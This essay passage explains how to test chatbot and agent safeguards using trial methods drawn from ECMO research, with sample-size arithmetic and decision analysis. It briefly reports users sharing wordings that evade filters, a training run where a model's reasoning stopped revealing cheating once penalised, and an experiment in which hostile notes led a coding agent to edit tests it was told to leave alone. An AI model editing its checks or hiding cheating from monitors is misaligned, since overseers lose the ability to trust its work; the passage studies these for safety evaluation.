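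Other differences make AI safeguards harder to study than ECMO. Hospitals know which of their patients are alive after 30 days, but a chatbot company seldom learns what happened to a user who logged off. A company may also replace its model several times a year, whereas human hearts work much as they did when ECLS-SHOCK began in 2019. Some users also work hard to defeat a filter, a problem that ECMO trials do not have.

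### Rare harms

The standard formula for the number of users a trial needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided 5% threshold for chance, and the 0.84 to an 80% probability of detecting the difference if it exists. For a safeguard that halves a harm affecting 1 user in 10,000, this gives:

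7.84 × 0.00015 ÷ 0.00005² ≈ 470,000

The requirement grows quickly as the harm gets rarer or the benefit smaller:

| Harm without the safeguard | Users per group to detect a halving | Users per group to detect a fall of one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 350 million |

A trial needs about 47 harmed users in the control group and 24 in the safeguard group to detect a halving of the harm, however rare the harm is. It therefore makes sense to recruit users at high risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent. If a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 fell entirely on these users, it would affect about 1 in 15 of them, and a trial would need only about 670 people per group.

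To find the 1,340 participants, the company would still have to screen about 890,000 users, nearly as many as the 940,000 in the larger trial. It would then need outcomes for only those 1,340 people, so it could realistically use interviews or medical records. But the trial would provide no evidence about people whose risk the software failed to notice.

If no users are harmed, the rule of thumb used above for the Utah pilots still gives an upper limit on the rate of harm. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p equals 3/n. So with no cases among 30,000 users, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take 3 million users with no cases.

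### Surrogate outcomes that researchers have checked

A company can also measure an outcome that is more common than the harm itself, such as bad replies. If 1% of replies in risky conversations are bad and a safeguard halves that, about 4,700 conversations per group should be enough to detect the difference. It is hard to know, though, whether fewer bad replies mean fewer harmed people.

Users who get bad replies may come to harm more often because they were in a worse state to begin with, so this correlation isn't enough to justify using reply quality as a proxy for harm. A series of randomised trials that measured both would give better support. Suppose that in ten trials of different safeguards, harm fell by about a quarter whenever bad replies fell by half, and hardly changed when bad replies hardly changed. Reply quality would then be a reasonable guide to whether an eleventh safeguard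 of the same kind reduces harm.

Somebody has to run those large trials first, so this is worthwhile only for a measure that the company will use repeatedly. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* advises researchers to weigh the cost of collecting outcomes that a platform doesn't record by default against the strength of the evidence for the outcomes it does record. A surrogate can also stop working. In Google's accidental training run, telltale words in the model's reasoning became a poor guide to cheating once the training penalised them.

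### Users who affect one another

An ordinary A/B test relies on each user's group assignment having no effect on other users. But if a filter stops an employee from getting dangerous instructions, a colleague in the control group may ask for them instead. The logs then show fewer harmful answers in the filtered group and more in the control group, although the filter only moved a request from one account to another.

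Shared resources cause a similar problem. A safeguard might send risky conversations to human reviewers who also handle complaints from everyone else. If the extra work slows their response to users in the control group, the safeguard will look better than it is.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as workplaces or schools, so that people who influence each other share the same version. This costs sample size, because people in one workplace tend to resemble each other and each extra colleague adds less information. The required number of users rises by a factor of:

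1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With 1,000 people per workplace and a ρ of 0.001, a trial needs twice as many users. With a ρ of 0.01 it needs eleven times as many. And sometimes there is only one group, such as a single company with a single queue for its reviewers. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* points to newer methods that can estimate some effects from one population, though only with additional assumptions.

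### Misusers who adapt

A banned user can open a new account. If the company randomly assigns accounts to two equal groups, one with the filter and one without, someone who opens three accounts has an 88% chance of getting at least one without it, and can then do everything from that account. Assigning devices or payment cards instead makes this harder, but determined people have more than one of those too.

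Misusers also learn how to evade safeguards. A filter might stop 80% of dangerous requests in its first week and only 30% three months later, after people have shared wordings that get past it. A two-week A/B test would miss the decline, so the company needs to repeat the test or keep a small holdout group for as long as it uses the filter.

If the holdout is 1% of accounts, someone with three accounts has only a 3% chance of finding an unfiltered one. A group this small can still be informative in a very large product. With 100 million users, it would contain a million people. If 1 in 10,000 of them came to harm and the filter halved that rate for everyone else, the company would see about 100 cases in the holdout group, compared with the 50 it would expect at the other users' rate.

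### Models that change during the test

Companies often extend a safeguard to more users while they are also replacing the model. This can create a false benefit even when chance decides who gets the safeguard. In the following invented example, the safeguard does nothing, but the new model harms half as many users as the old one:

| | Users with safeguard | Harmed | Users without | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
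| Old model | 100,000 | 200 | 900,000 | 1,800 |
| New model | 900,000 | 900 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 1,000,000 | 1,900 |

Judged by the totals, the safeguard prevents 42% of the harm. Within each model, the rates with and without it are identical.

The solution is to randomise within each version, compare users of the same version, and then average the results. The company also learns whether the safeguard matters less as the models improve, although the sample for each version is smaller and the company still has to guess how well the safeguard will work on the next model.

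### Reluctance to withhold protection

Staff who believe in a safeguard may refuse to leave anyone without it. Even then, a company can often collect evidence about whether the safeguard works without permanently denying anyone protection.

If a safeguard will take a month to release anyway, developers can randomise the order in which users get it. Each week another randomly chosen quarter of the users gets the safeguard, and analysts compare users who have it with those still waiting. They must compare them in the same week, so that any general trend affects both groups equally. A staged rollout like this can't reveal a benefit that takes longer to appear than the rollout lasts.

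Another option is to use the safeguard's own threshold. Many filters give each conversation a risk score and act only above a cutoff, say 0.80. Conversations that score 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly the same, but only the latter trigger the filter. If the rate of bad outcomes rises steadily with the score to 4% just below 0.80, then drops to 2.5% just above it, the filter has probably lowered the rate there by about 1.5 percentage points.

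That estimate applies only to borderline conversations, and the filter may work better or worse on the most dangerous ones. The method also fails if something else, such as human review, starts at 0.80, or if users learn to keep their scores just under that cutoff. A company that is unsure where to put the cutoff could apply the filter at random to conversations scoring between 0.75 and 0.85, and always apply it above that range.

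If the company will not randomise anything, it can still use a comparison group. Suppose it launches a filter in one country, where bad replies fall from 10 per thousand to 6, while in a similar country without the filter they fall from 9 to 7. The drop is 4 in the first country and 2 in the second, so the filter's estimated effect is the difference, a reduction of 2 per thousand. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the filter. If no single country is similar enough, analysts can combine several to make a comparison.

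### Planning an observational study as if it were a trial

In target trial emulation, analysts write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run and copy each part as closely as their records allow. Reep, Wils and Heunks (2025), in *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care*, explain that researchers with a ready-made database easily skip the basic step of deciding exactly what they want to know. Anyone planning a real trial has to take that step.

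Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Left ventricular unloading during extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, with data from the registry of the Extracorporeal Life Support Organization. They studied whether a second device to relieve the left ventricle helped people survive when they received ECMO during a cardiac arrest.

The protocol begins with eligibility. A trial can admit patients based only on what doctors know at the time, so an emulation should not use later information to include or exclude anyone. Ling and colleagues included 3,215 adults treated between 2020 and 2023.

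The next element is time zero, when a patient meets the entry criteria and follow-up begins. In a randomised trial, this is also about when treatment is randomly assigned. Ling and colleagues set time zero at the start of ECMO. They compared two strategies, ECMO alone and ECMO plus either a balloon pump or a small pump inside the heart, and the outcome was survival time up to 90 days. Because treatment had not been randomly assigned, they matched 621 patients who had the second device with 621 who did not.

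The second device made no clear difference to survival (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.08). Kidney complications (odds ratio 1.55) and bleeding in the brain or spinal cord (odds ratio 1.75) were more common with it.

Ling and colleagues replied to criticism of the study in *Missing the target in target trial emulation* (2025). One weakness is immortal time bias, because follow-up began with ECMO but the groups depended on whether patients later received a second device. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the device's benefit, and they could not correct for it because the registry doesn't record when doctors inserted the device.

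The second device may still help patients, even though it showed no clear benefit with a bias in its favour. Doctors may have chosen it for the weakest hearts, which would have biased the results against it, and the registry doesn't record how weak those hearts were. The complication figures are also uncertain, because patients with the second device spent about 23 hours longer on ECMO and so had more time to have a complication.

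The choice of time zero, the point at which follow-up starts, can change a study's result. In *Early versus delayed impella unloading during venoarterial ECMO for cardiogenic shock*, early use of the Impella pump appeared to increase the need for kidney support such as dialysis. Follow-up in the delayed group began only when the pump went in, so patients who had already started kidney support while waiting were excluded. This removed 56 patients from the delayed group and 12 from the early group. When the researchers started follow-up at the beginning of ECMO for everyone, the apparent harm disappeared.

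### Handling the wait for treatment

If the records show when events happened, analysts can remove the bias from early deaths by entering each patient in both groups. For example, the strategies might be "second device within 24 hours" and "no second device". A patient who dies after six hours without a second device had followed both strategies until then, so the death counts in both groups. A patient who gets the device after ten hours stays in the device group and leaves the other at that point. A patient still without it after 24 hours leaves the device group. The analysts then give extra weight to the patients who remain, so that they also represent similar patients who left.

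In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients died early, and a useless treatment given at random to 300 of the rest appeared to cut mortality by 8 percentage points. If every patient is placed in both groups, the 100 early deaths count in each. Each of the 300 treated patients is then counted as three people, and each of the 600 untreated patients as one and a half. Both groups now have about 500 deaths in 1,000, so the treatment no longer appears to cut mortality.

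Alternatively, analysts can start a new emulated trial each day. *Levosimendan in patients undergoing extracorporeal membrane oxygenation after cardiac surgery* did this for a heart drug. For each day when a patient started the drug, the researchers compared patients who started it that day with those still alive and on ECMO who had not yet received it. A patient could enter several of these trials.

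Both methods depend on accurate times, which registries often lack. For ECMO during cardiac arrest, Soumagnac and colleagues want registries to record when doctors decided to use it, when they began inserting the tubes, when blood started flowing and when resuscitation ended. AI companies are much better placed, because their logs can record when each warning appeared, to the second.

Even when logs record exactly when people acted, though, they don't show why. Suppose a chatbot offers an optional reminder to take a break. An analyst could take everyone who used the chatbot for more than an hour on a given day and had never switched the reminder on before, then compare those who switched it on that day with those who didn't. Time zero would be clear, but people who switch on a reminder have often just decided to cut down. As with Facebook's advertisements, adjusting for even thousands of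 recorded features may not correct for that difference.

Reep and colleagues add that every eligible patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. If a filter acts on every message above a certain risk score, an emulated trial has no unfiltered messages above that score to use for comparison.

### How well emulation works

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of emulations and real trials. The correlation between their results was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation copied the trial's design most closely. The emulations showed little bias on average. These findings broadly agree with RCT-DUPLICATE, whose pairs were among the 106.

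Nearly all the pairs concerned drugs, and only two concerned medical devices. The review's criteria rule out counting an emulation as close if treatment starts in hospital, which would exclude any study of ECMO. The correlation of 0.83 is therefore little reassurance about the reliability of observational studies of ECMO, and even less about those of AI.

Calling a study a target trial emulation also doesn't guarantee its quality. *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* examined 237 studies that used the label and found that only 134 had explicitly written a protocol for the trial they were emulating. Even a careful emulation is limited by its data. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* argues that the method works best when bias comes from a flaw in the study's design, and is less reliable when the records lack essential information.

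### Randomising checks within an AI agent's run

With AI agents, researchers can randomise whether a safeguard checks each step of a run, a kind of experiment that would be hard to do in a hospital. An agent that works for a shop might look up a customer's account, read an order and then cancel it, and a safeguard could check any of those steps. Randomising whole runs would show whether checking everything helps. The Stanford paper *Knowing When to Intervene* randomised each step to find out which ones are worth checking.

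Each time the agent proposed an action during a task, the software paused the action and randomly assigned it, with even odds, to be reviewed by a stronger AI model or carried out at once. In the shop experiment, the reviewer could approve the action, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The outcome was whether the agent completed the whole task.

The researchers used these runs to estimate three quantities. For a proposal to cancel an order, they are:

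- the effect of reviewing that proposal when chance still decides about later reviews
- the effect of reviewing it when no later reviews follow
- the gain from reviewing every cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing anything.

These can differ, because a review helps less if a later one would have caught the same mistake. When later reviews stay random, randomisation alone gives an unbiased estimate, because the researchers collected the data that way. But a run with ten more steps has only about one chance in a thousand of receiving no further reviews. The other two estimates therefore rely on a statistical model of how a review's effect depends on what has happened so far, and they may be wrong if the model is wrong.

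In the shop simulation, each of two agents made 2,280 runs. For the agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano, reviews improved the success rate when it proposed to cancel an order or change the items in it, but their effect on payment changes was unclear. For the agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing steps that only looked something up had almost no effect on average, but reviewing one type of lookup, requests for a customer's account details, did help. A company that saw only the average might have dropped that useful check.

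The researchers also tested their model's predictions for GPT-5 nano. They chose nine simple policies, such as reviewing every request for order details, and ran the agent 456 more times under each. All nine policies raised the success rate, as the model had predicted, and for eight of them the new estimate fell within the model's confidence interval. These results support the model well, at least in this simulation.

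A second experiment used a simulated phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's actions that involved times and calculations raised its score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one action in that category, converting a date and time into a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the experiment examined 49 overlapping groups of actions, and about two of those intervals would exclude zero even if reviews had no effect. The researchers recommend confirming promising targets in separate trials.

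The third experiment randomised an attack instead of a safeguard. A coding agent had up to six attempts at a problem and was told not to edit the tests that checked its work. After a failed attempt, it received either a neutral note or a hostile one that encouraged it to break the rules. The hostile note raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). The intervals overlap, so the attack may not have been more effective later. If it was, a company with few reviewers should concentrate them on agents running out of attempts.

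All three experiments used fairly small models and artificial tasks, and an AI model played the customers and phone users. The two experiments on reviews measured how well the agent did its task, not whether reviews prevented harm. In live use, a company would probably randomise reviews only for actions it could undo, so it would learn nothing about reviews of the most dangerous actions.

### A plan for testing one chatbot safeguard

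A hypothetical safeguard applies when users tell a chatbot that they are about to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The chatbot currently adds a general reminder to see a doctor. With the safeguard, it would ask what the medicine is for, explain the risks of stopping suddenly and offer to draft a message to the user's doctor or pharmacist.

The company starts with replay, running 2,000 past conversations through both versions. Clinicians compare the replies without knowing which version produced each one. If the new replies are worse, or if the software often reacts to people who are discussing somebody else's medicine, the engineers fix the problem before any user sees the change.

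In the trial, the detection software runs in the background for everyone. Users enter when it first detects a plan to stop a medicine, and that moment is time zero. The company then randomly assigns them to the old or new response, separately for each version of the model, and they keep that response in later conversations. Because the software selects users the same way before assignment, the company can compare just these users without the bias that comes from comparing conversations with and without a warning.

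Two weeks later, a short survey asks users whether they stopped the medicine or changed the dose without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. If 30% of the control group did so and the company hopes to reduce that to 25%, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,250 answers per group. At a 40% response rate, the company needs about 3,100 users per group.

The survey is the weakest part of the plan. People who became ill may not answer, and those who have just read a warning may be less willing to admit that they ignored it. If 40% of one group and 33% of the other reply, the respondents in the two groups may not be comparable. The company should telephone a random sample of non-respondents and ask some users for permission to see their pharmacy records, which do not depend on self-reporting.

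Stopping a medicine is a fairly good surrogate for illness where randomised trials have shown that the medicine prevents harm. The trial is too small to measure serious illness directly. If 1 in 1,000 of these users would normally go to hospital within two weeks, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 47,000 people per group.

Before enrolling the first user, the company publishes the trial protocol, including the sample size, the single main outcome and any subgroups it will examine, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* recommends. Someone outside the product team should also check the results halfway through and have the authority to stop the trial if the new version is clearly doing harm.

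If the safeguard works, the company gives it to most users but keeps a random 5% of newly detected users on the old response. With 10,000 newly detected users a month and the same response rate, that group supplies about 200 survey answers a month. After each major model change, three or four months of answers would be enough to tell whether a benefit of 5 percentage points had disappeared. The benefit might disappear because the new model already handles these conversations well, in which case the company could remove the safeguard.

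## How much evidence to require before adopting a safeguard

A randomised trial of a chatbot safeguard can take months, and in the meantime the company has to decide whether to give all its users the safeguard immediately or hold it back until the results are in. Doctors have long argued about the same choice, often citing a joke about parachutes.

### The parachute argument

In their satirical paper *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that some people have survived falls without one, and that people who jump without a parachute probably differ from other jumpers in their mental health. They ended by inviting the strictest supporters of evidence-based medicine to volunteer for a placebo-controlled trial of parachutes.

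The article's serious point is that common sense can sometimes settle whether a treatment works, but it also contains a warning against relying on common sense too often. Observational studies had linked hormone replacement therapy with less heart disease, but randomised trials then found that it raised the risk.

The argument works for parachutes because almost everyone who falls from an aircraft dies without one and lives with one. When death is that certain without the safeguard, a few survivors are enough evidence. In ECLS-SHOCK, by contrast, 51% of the control group were alive 30 days after cardiogenic shock without routine ECMO. Suppose ECMO has no effect, and a hospital tries it on ten patients who each have an even chance of surviving. There is about a one in six chance that at least seven will survive. If 500 hospitals did the same, roughly 85 would get results that good, and their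 doctors might well be convinced that ECMO works.

Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018), in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, found 35 articles that compared a particular medical practice to a parachute, and trials of 22 of those practices. The trials supported six practices, rejected five and gave mixed results for five, while the other six trials had stopped early or were still under way. Where they could calculate the benefit, it was between 11 and 31 percentage points, compared with more than 99 for a parachute.

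These figures may make the argument look a little weaker than it is, because few people write articles to defend a treatment that nobody doubts. The 13 practices without a trial include emergency airway management, which hardly any doctor would agree to withhold. Still, the confidence expressed in the articles was clearly a poor guide to the trials' results.

Hayes and colleagues also cite a review of more than 80,000 medical practices that found only one with a reliably large effect on deaths. That practice, ECMO for newborns with severe respiratory failure, lowered mortality by about 33 percentage points. Even that benefit is far smaller than a parachute's, and it did not show what ECMO would do for adults after a heart attack.

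The cancer drug dostarlimab is a harder case. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* describes the first 12 patients to take it for one type of rectal cancer. The tumours disappeared in all 12 by every standard test, and no patient had needed surgery. Such tumours rarely vanish by themselves, so the drug almost certainly worked on them. But 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and a vanished tumour is a surrogate for long-term survival. Doctors could still need a control group to find out whether patients live longer by skipping surgery, even if they may not need one to know that the drug shrinks tumours.

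Some software fixes, like parachutes, have effects that are obvious without a trial. If a chatbot reveals private data whenever someone types a certain phrase, and stops after a patch, engineers can be sure that the patch stopped that leak. The effect of a safeguard against self-harm is harder to see, because most users at risk come to no harm in a given week whatever the chatbot does.

### The case for acting early

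*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments will neglect some risks if they demand strong evidence before regulating AI. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there are no past records of an unprecedented disaster. The paper's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which launched safely nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Nine safe launches are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch, so that record was little reason for reassurance.

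Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. That is a good reason to be suspicious when an industry demands proof before accepting a rule, but it does not show that any particular AI safeguard works.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these would produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Hardly any would require a company to use a particular filter or warning. The paper therefore makes a strong case for collecting evidence early and a much weaker one for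 adopting untested safeguards.

Casper and colleagues criticised an earlier article by Rishi Bommasani and others, which said that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. The two sides are closer than this suggests. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that medicine prioritises randomised trials, but they think the science of AI is too immature for policymakers to do the same. They would also accept simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They point out that people can predict the terrible harm a nuclear weapon would cause without seeing one explode.

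Bommasani and colleagues also warn that AI could cause irreversible harm, and they recommend several of the measures on Casper's list, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But they put more emphasis than Casper and colleagues on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of marginal risk is partly speculative, so a government that waits for a firm estimate could wait a very long time.

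*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) tries to combine the two positions. It recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their rules. This is sensible, but it works only if the monitoring could reveal a failure. Neither the German death rates for ECMO nor counts of flags and account bans could do that.

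Someone also has to revise recommendations when new evidence arrives. After ECLS-SHOCK, the American heart guidelines committee downgraded its recommendation for routine ECMO. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to American regulators, notes that no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus on AI.

### What an untested safeguard can cost

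A safeguard that doesn't improve safety can still block harmless conversations and take up engineers' time. It can also make people less careful. Suppose a chatbot would cause 100 harms a month without any safeguards, and human reviewers prevent 30 of them. The company replaces the reviewers with a filter that it thinks will prevent 50. If the filter prevents none, harms rise from 70 a month to 100, while the managers believe they have fallen to 50.

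*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* identifies 396 medical reversals, cases in which a trial contradicted an established practice. That number is not a failure rate, partly because journal editors choose which trials to publish and may prefer surprising ones.

Testing can also show the value of a safeguard that ordinary records would make look pointless. Mukundan and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did better while they had it, but worse than the control group once they lost it. A version with safeguards designed for tutoring largely avoided that harm. A school that recorded only practice scores would have missed the harm and seen no need for the safeguards.

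Waiting until everyone has a safeguard makes a trial harder to run. ENTtoday (2019) discusses a sequel to the parachute joke, a real randomised trial in which people jumped from aircraft with or without a parachute. The parachutes made no difference because the aircraft were parked on the ground. The trial's serious conclusion was that once people believe in a treatment, a trial may attract mainly those with little to gain from it. METR had this problem when developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

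Staff who have relied on a filter for two years may refuse to switch it off for even a few users. If a law requires the filter for everyone, switching it off may be illegal.

### A worked decision

Suppose a safeguard has an even chance of preventing 50 harms a month and otherwise prevents none. Either way, it wrongly interrupts 10,000 conversations a month. If the company considers 500 interruptions as bad as one harm, the interruptions are as bad as 20 harms a month. That ratio is a value judgement. If the company instead considered 200 interruptions as bad as one harm, they would be as bad as 50 harms a month, and the safeguard would have no net benefit even if it worked.

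With a cost of 20, giving the untested safeguard to everyone prevents, on average, the equivalent of 5 harms a month:

0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5

Now suppose the company first runs a two-month trial on half its users. It gets only half the expected benefit during the trial, so it gives up 2.5 a month, or 5 in total. Afterwards it keeps the safeguard only if it works:

0.5 × (50 − 20) = 15

The company is then 10 a month better off than if it had adopted the safeguard untested, so it recovers the 5 within about two weeks. Over a year, including the trial, testing first is worth 155, compared with 60 for adopting the safeguard untested.

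This assumes that the trial gives a clear answer, which it will if the chatbot would cause 100 harms a month without the safeguard and the company can count them all. A working safeguard would leave about 50 harms in the group that has it and 100 in the group that doesn't, and random variation would rarely obscure a difference that large.

But if the chatbot causes 1,000 harms a month, preventing 50 is a fall of only 5%, and the trial would detect it about one time in five. Dropping the safeguard because the trial found no effect would be a mistake, because the chance that it works would have fallen only from 50% to about 45%, and the expected number of harms prevented each month (45% of 50) would still be more than 20. The company would need to run the trial for about a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, and by then it may have replaced the model.

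Changing the benefit or the cost can reverse the decision. In the table below, the trial again lasts two months, includes half the users and gives a clear answer:

| Safeguard | Harms prevented a month, if it works | Monthly cost | Monthly value without a trial | Given up during the trial | Monthly gain after the trial | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Two weeks |
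| Nearly free | 50 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 0.5 | Four years |
| Much larger benefit | 500 | 20 | 230 | 230 | 10 | 23 months |
| More expensive | 50 | 30 | 0 (not adopted) | 5 | 10 | Two weeks |

A nearly free safeguard is usually worth adopting at once, because a trial could save the company very little. Adopting the expensive safeguard untested would lose the company 5 a month on average, but it is still worth testing. Weak evidence is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an expensive safeguard.

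With the much larger benefit, a trial that withholds the safeguard from half the users gives up too much, but a smaller one may not. If the company withholds it from only 5% of users for two months, it gives up a benefit of 23 instead of 230 and makes that up in a little over two months. But if the safeguard works, about 50 harms that it would have prevented will occur in that group.

Catastrophes are different because one would probably not happen during a trial. Suppose a safeguard is meant to prevent an event that is as bad as 50,000 ordinary harms and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month. If the safeguard works, it prevents the equivalent of 50 harms a month on average. If it has an even chance of working and its drawbacks are as bad as 20 harms a month, adopting it untested is again worth 5 a month. But a two-month trial would end without a catastrophe 99.8% of the time, so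 the company would give up some protection and learn almost nothing. It should adopt the safeguard and look for other evidence, such as by having its own staff attack the system.

This argument relies on two numbers that nobody can check, the 50,000 and the 1 in 1,000. Anyone who raises the first to 5 million can justify almost any measure, including measures that conflict with one another. Safeguards can also be hard to reverse. A company can switch off its own filter in minutes, while a legislature may need years to repeal a law that requires one, so a legal requirement should generally need better evidence than a voluntary trial run.

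### What a regulator could ask developers to show

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" before relying on an AI system's conclusions about people, such as job applicants. The institution states exactly what it claims, what evidence supports the claim, and which people and settings the evidence covers. It also names who can suspend the system and lists the changes, such as a new model, that would require reassessment. An assessor then reaches one of four findings.

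The proposal was not written for safeguards, but it adapts easily. The examples here are invented:

| Finding | Response | Example for a chatbot safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning | Reword or withdraw it | "Conversations are safer", with no stated outcome |
| The claim is clear but lacks evidence | Get more evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on it | "Fewer users harm themselves", supported only by a fall in bad replies |
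| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use | "This model gives fewer bad replies in English", supported by blinded ratings |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Stop relying on it and review earlier decisions | "Fewer users stop their medicines", contradicted by a large trial |

OpenAI's October 2025 figures for ChatGPT would support only a claim about the model's replies. A regulator should also ask for evidence from real users. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The chatbots did well when researchers tested them alone, but participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual sources of information.

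Mukundan and colleagues want to require stronger evidence when the possible consequences are more serious. That rule would delay protection where people need it most if regulators applied it carelessly to safeguards. It makes more sense for regulators to separate adopting a safeguard from relying on it. A company could add a promising filter against a severe harm on fairly weak evidence, as long as the filter has few downsides. It should need much stronger evidence before it uses the filter to justify dismissing its human reviewers or releasing a more dangerous model.

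Regulators would also have to leave room for trials. Mukundan and colleagues suggest they could authorise controlled evaluations separately, with protections for the people involved. A rule requiring a filter could allow a small holdout group for a fixed period, under independent supervision. Nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases lead to better decisions. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.
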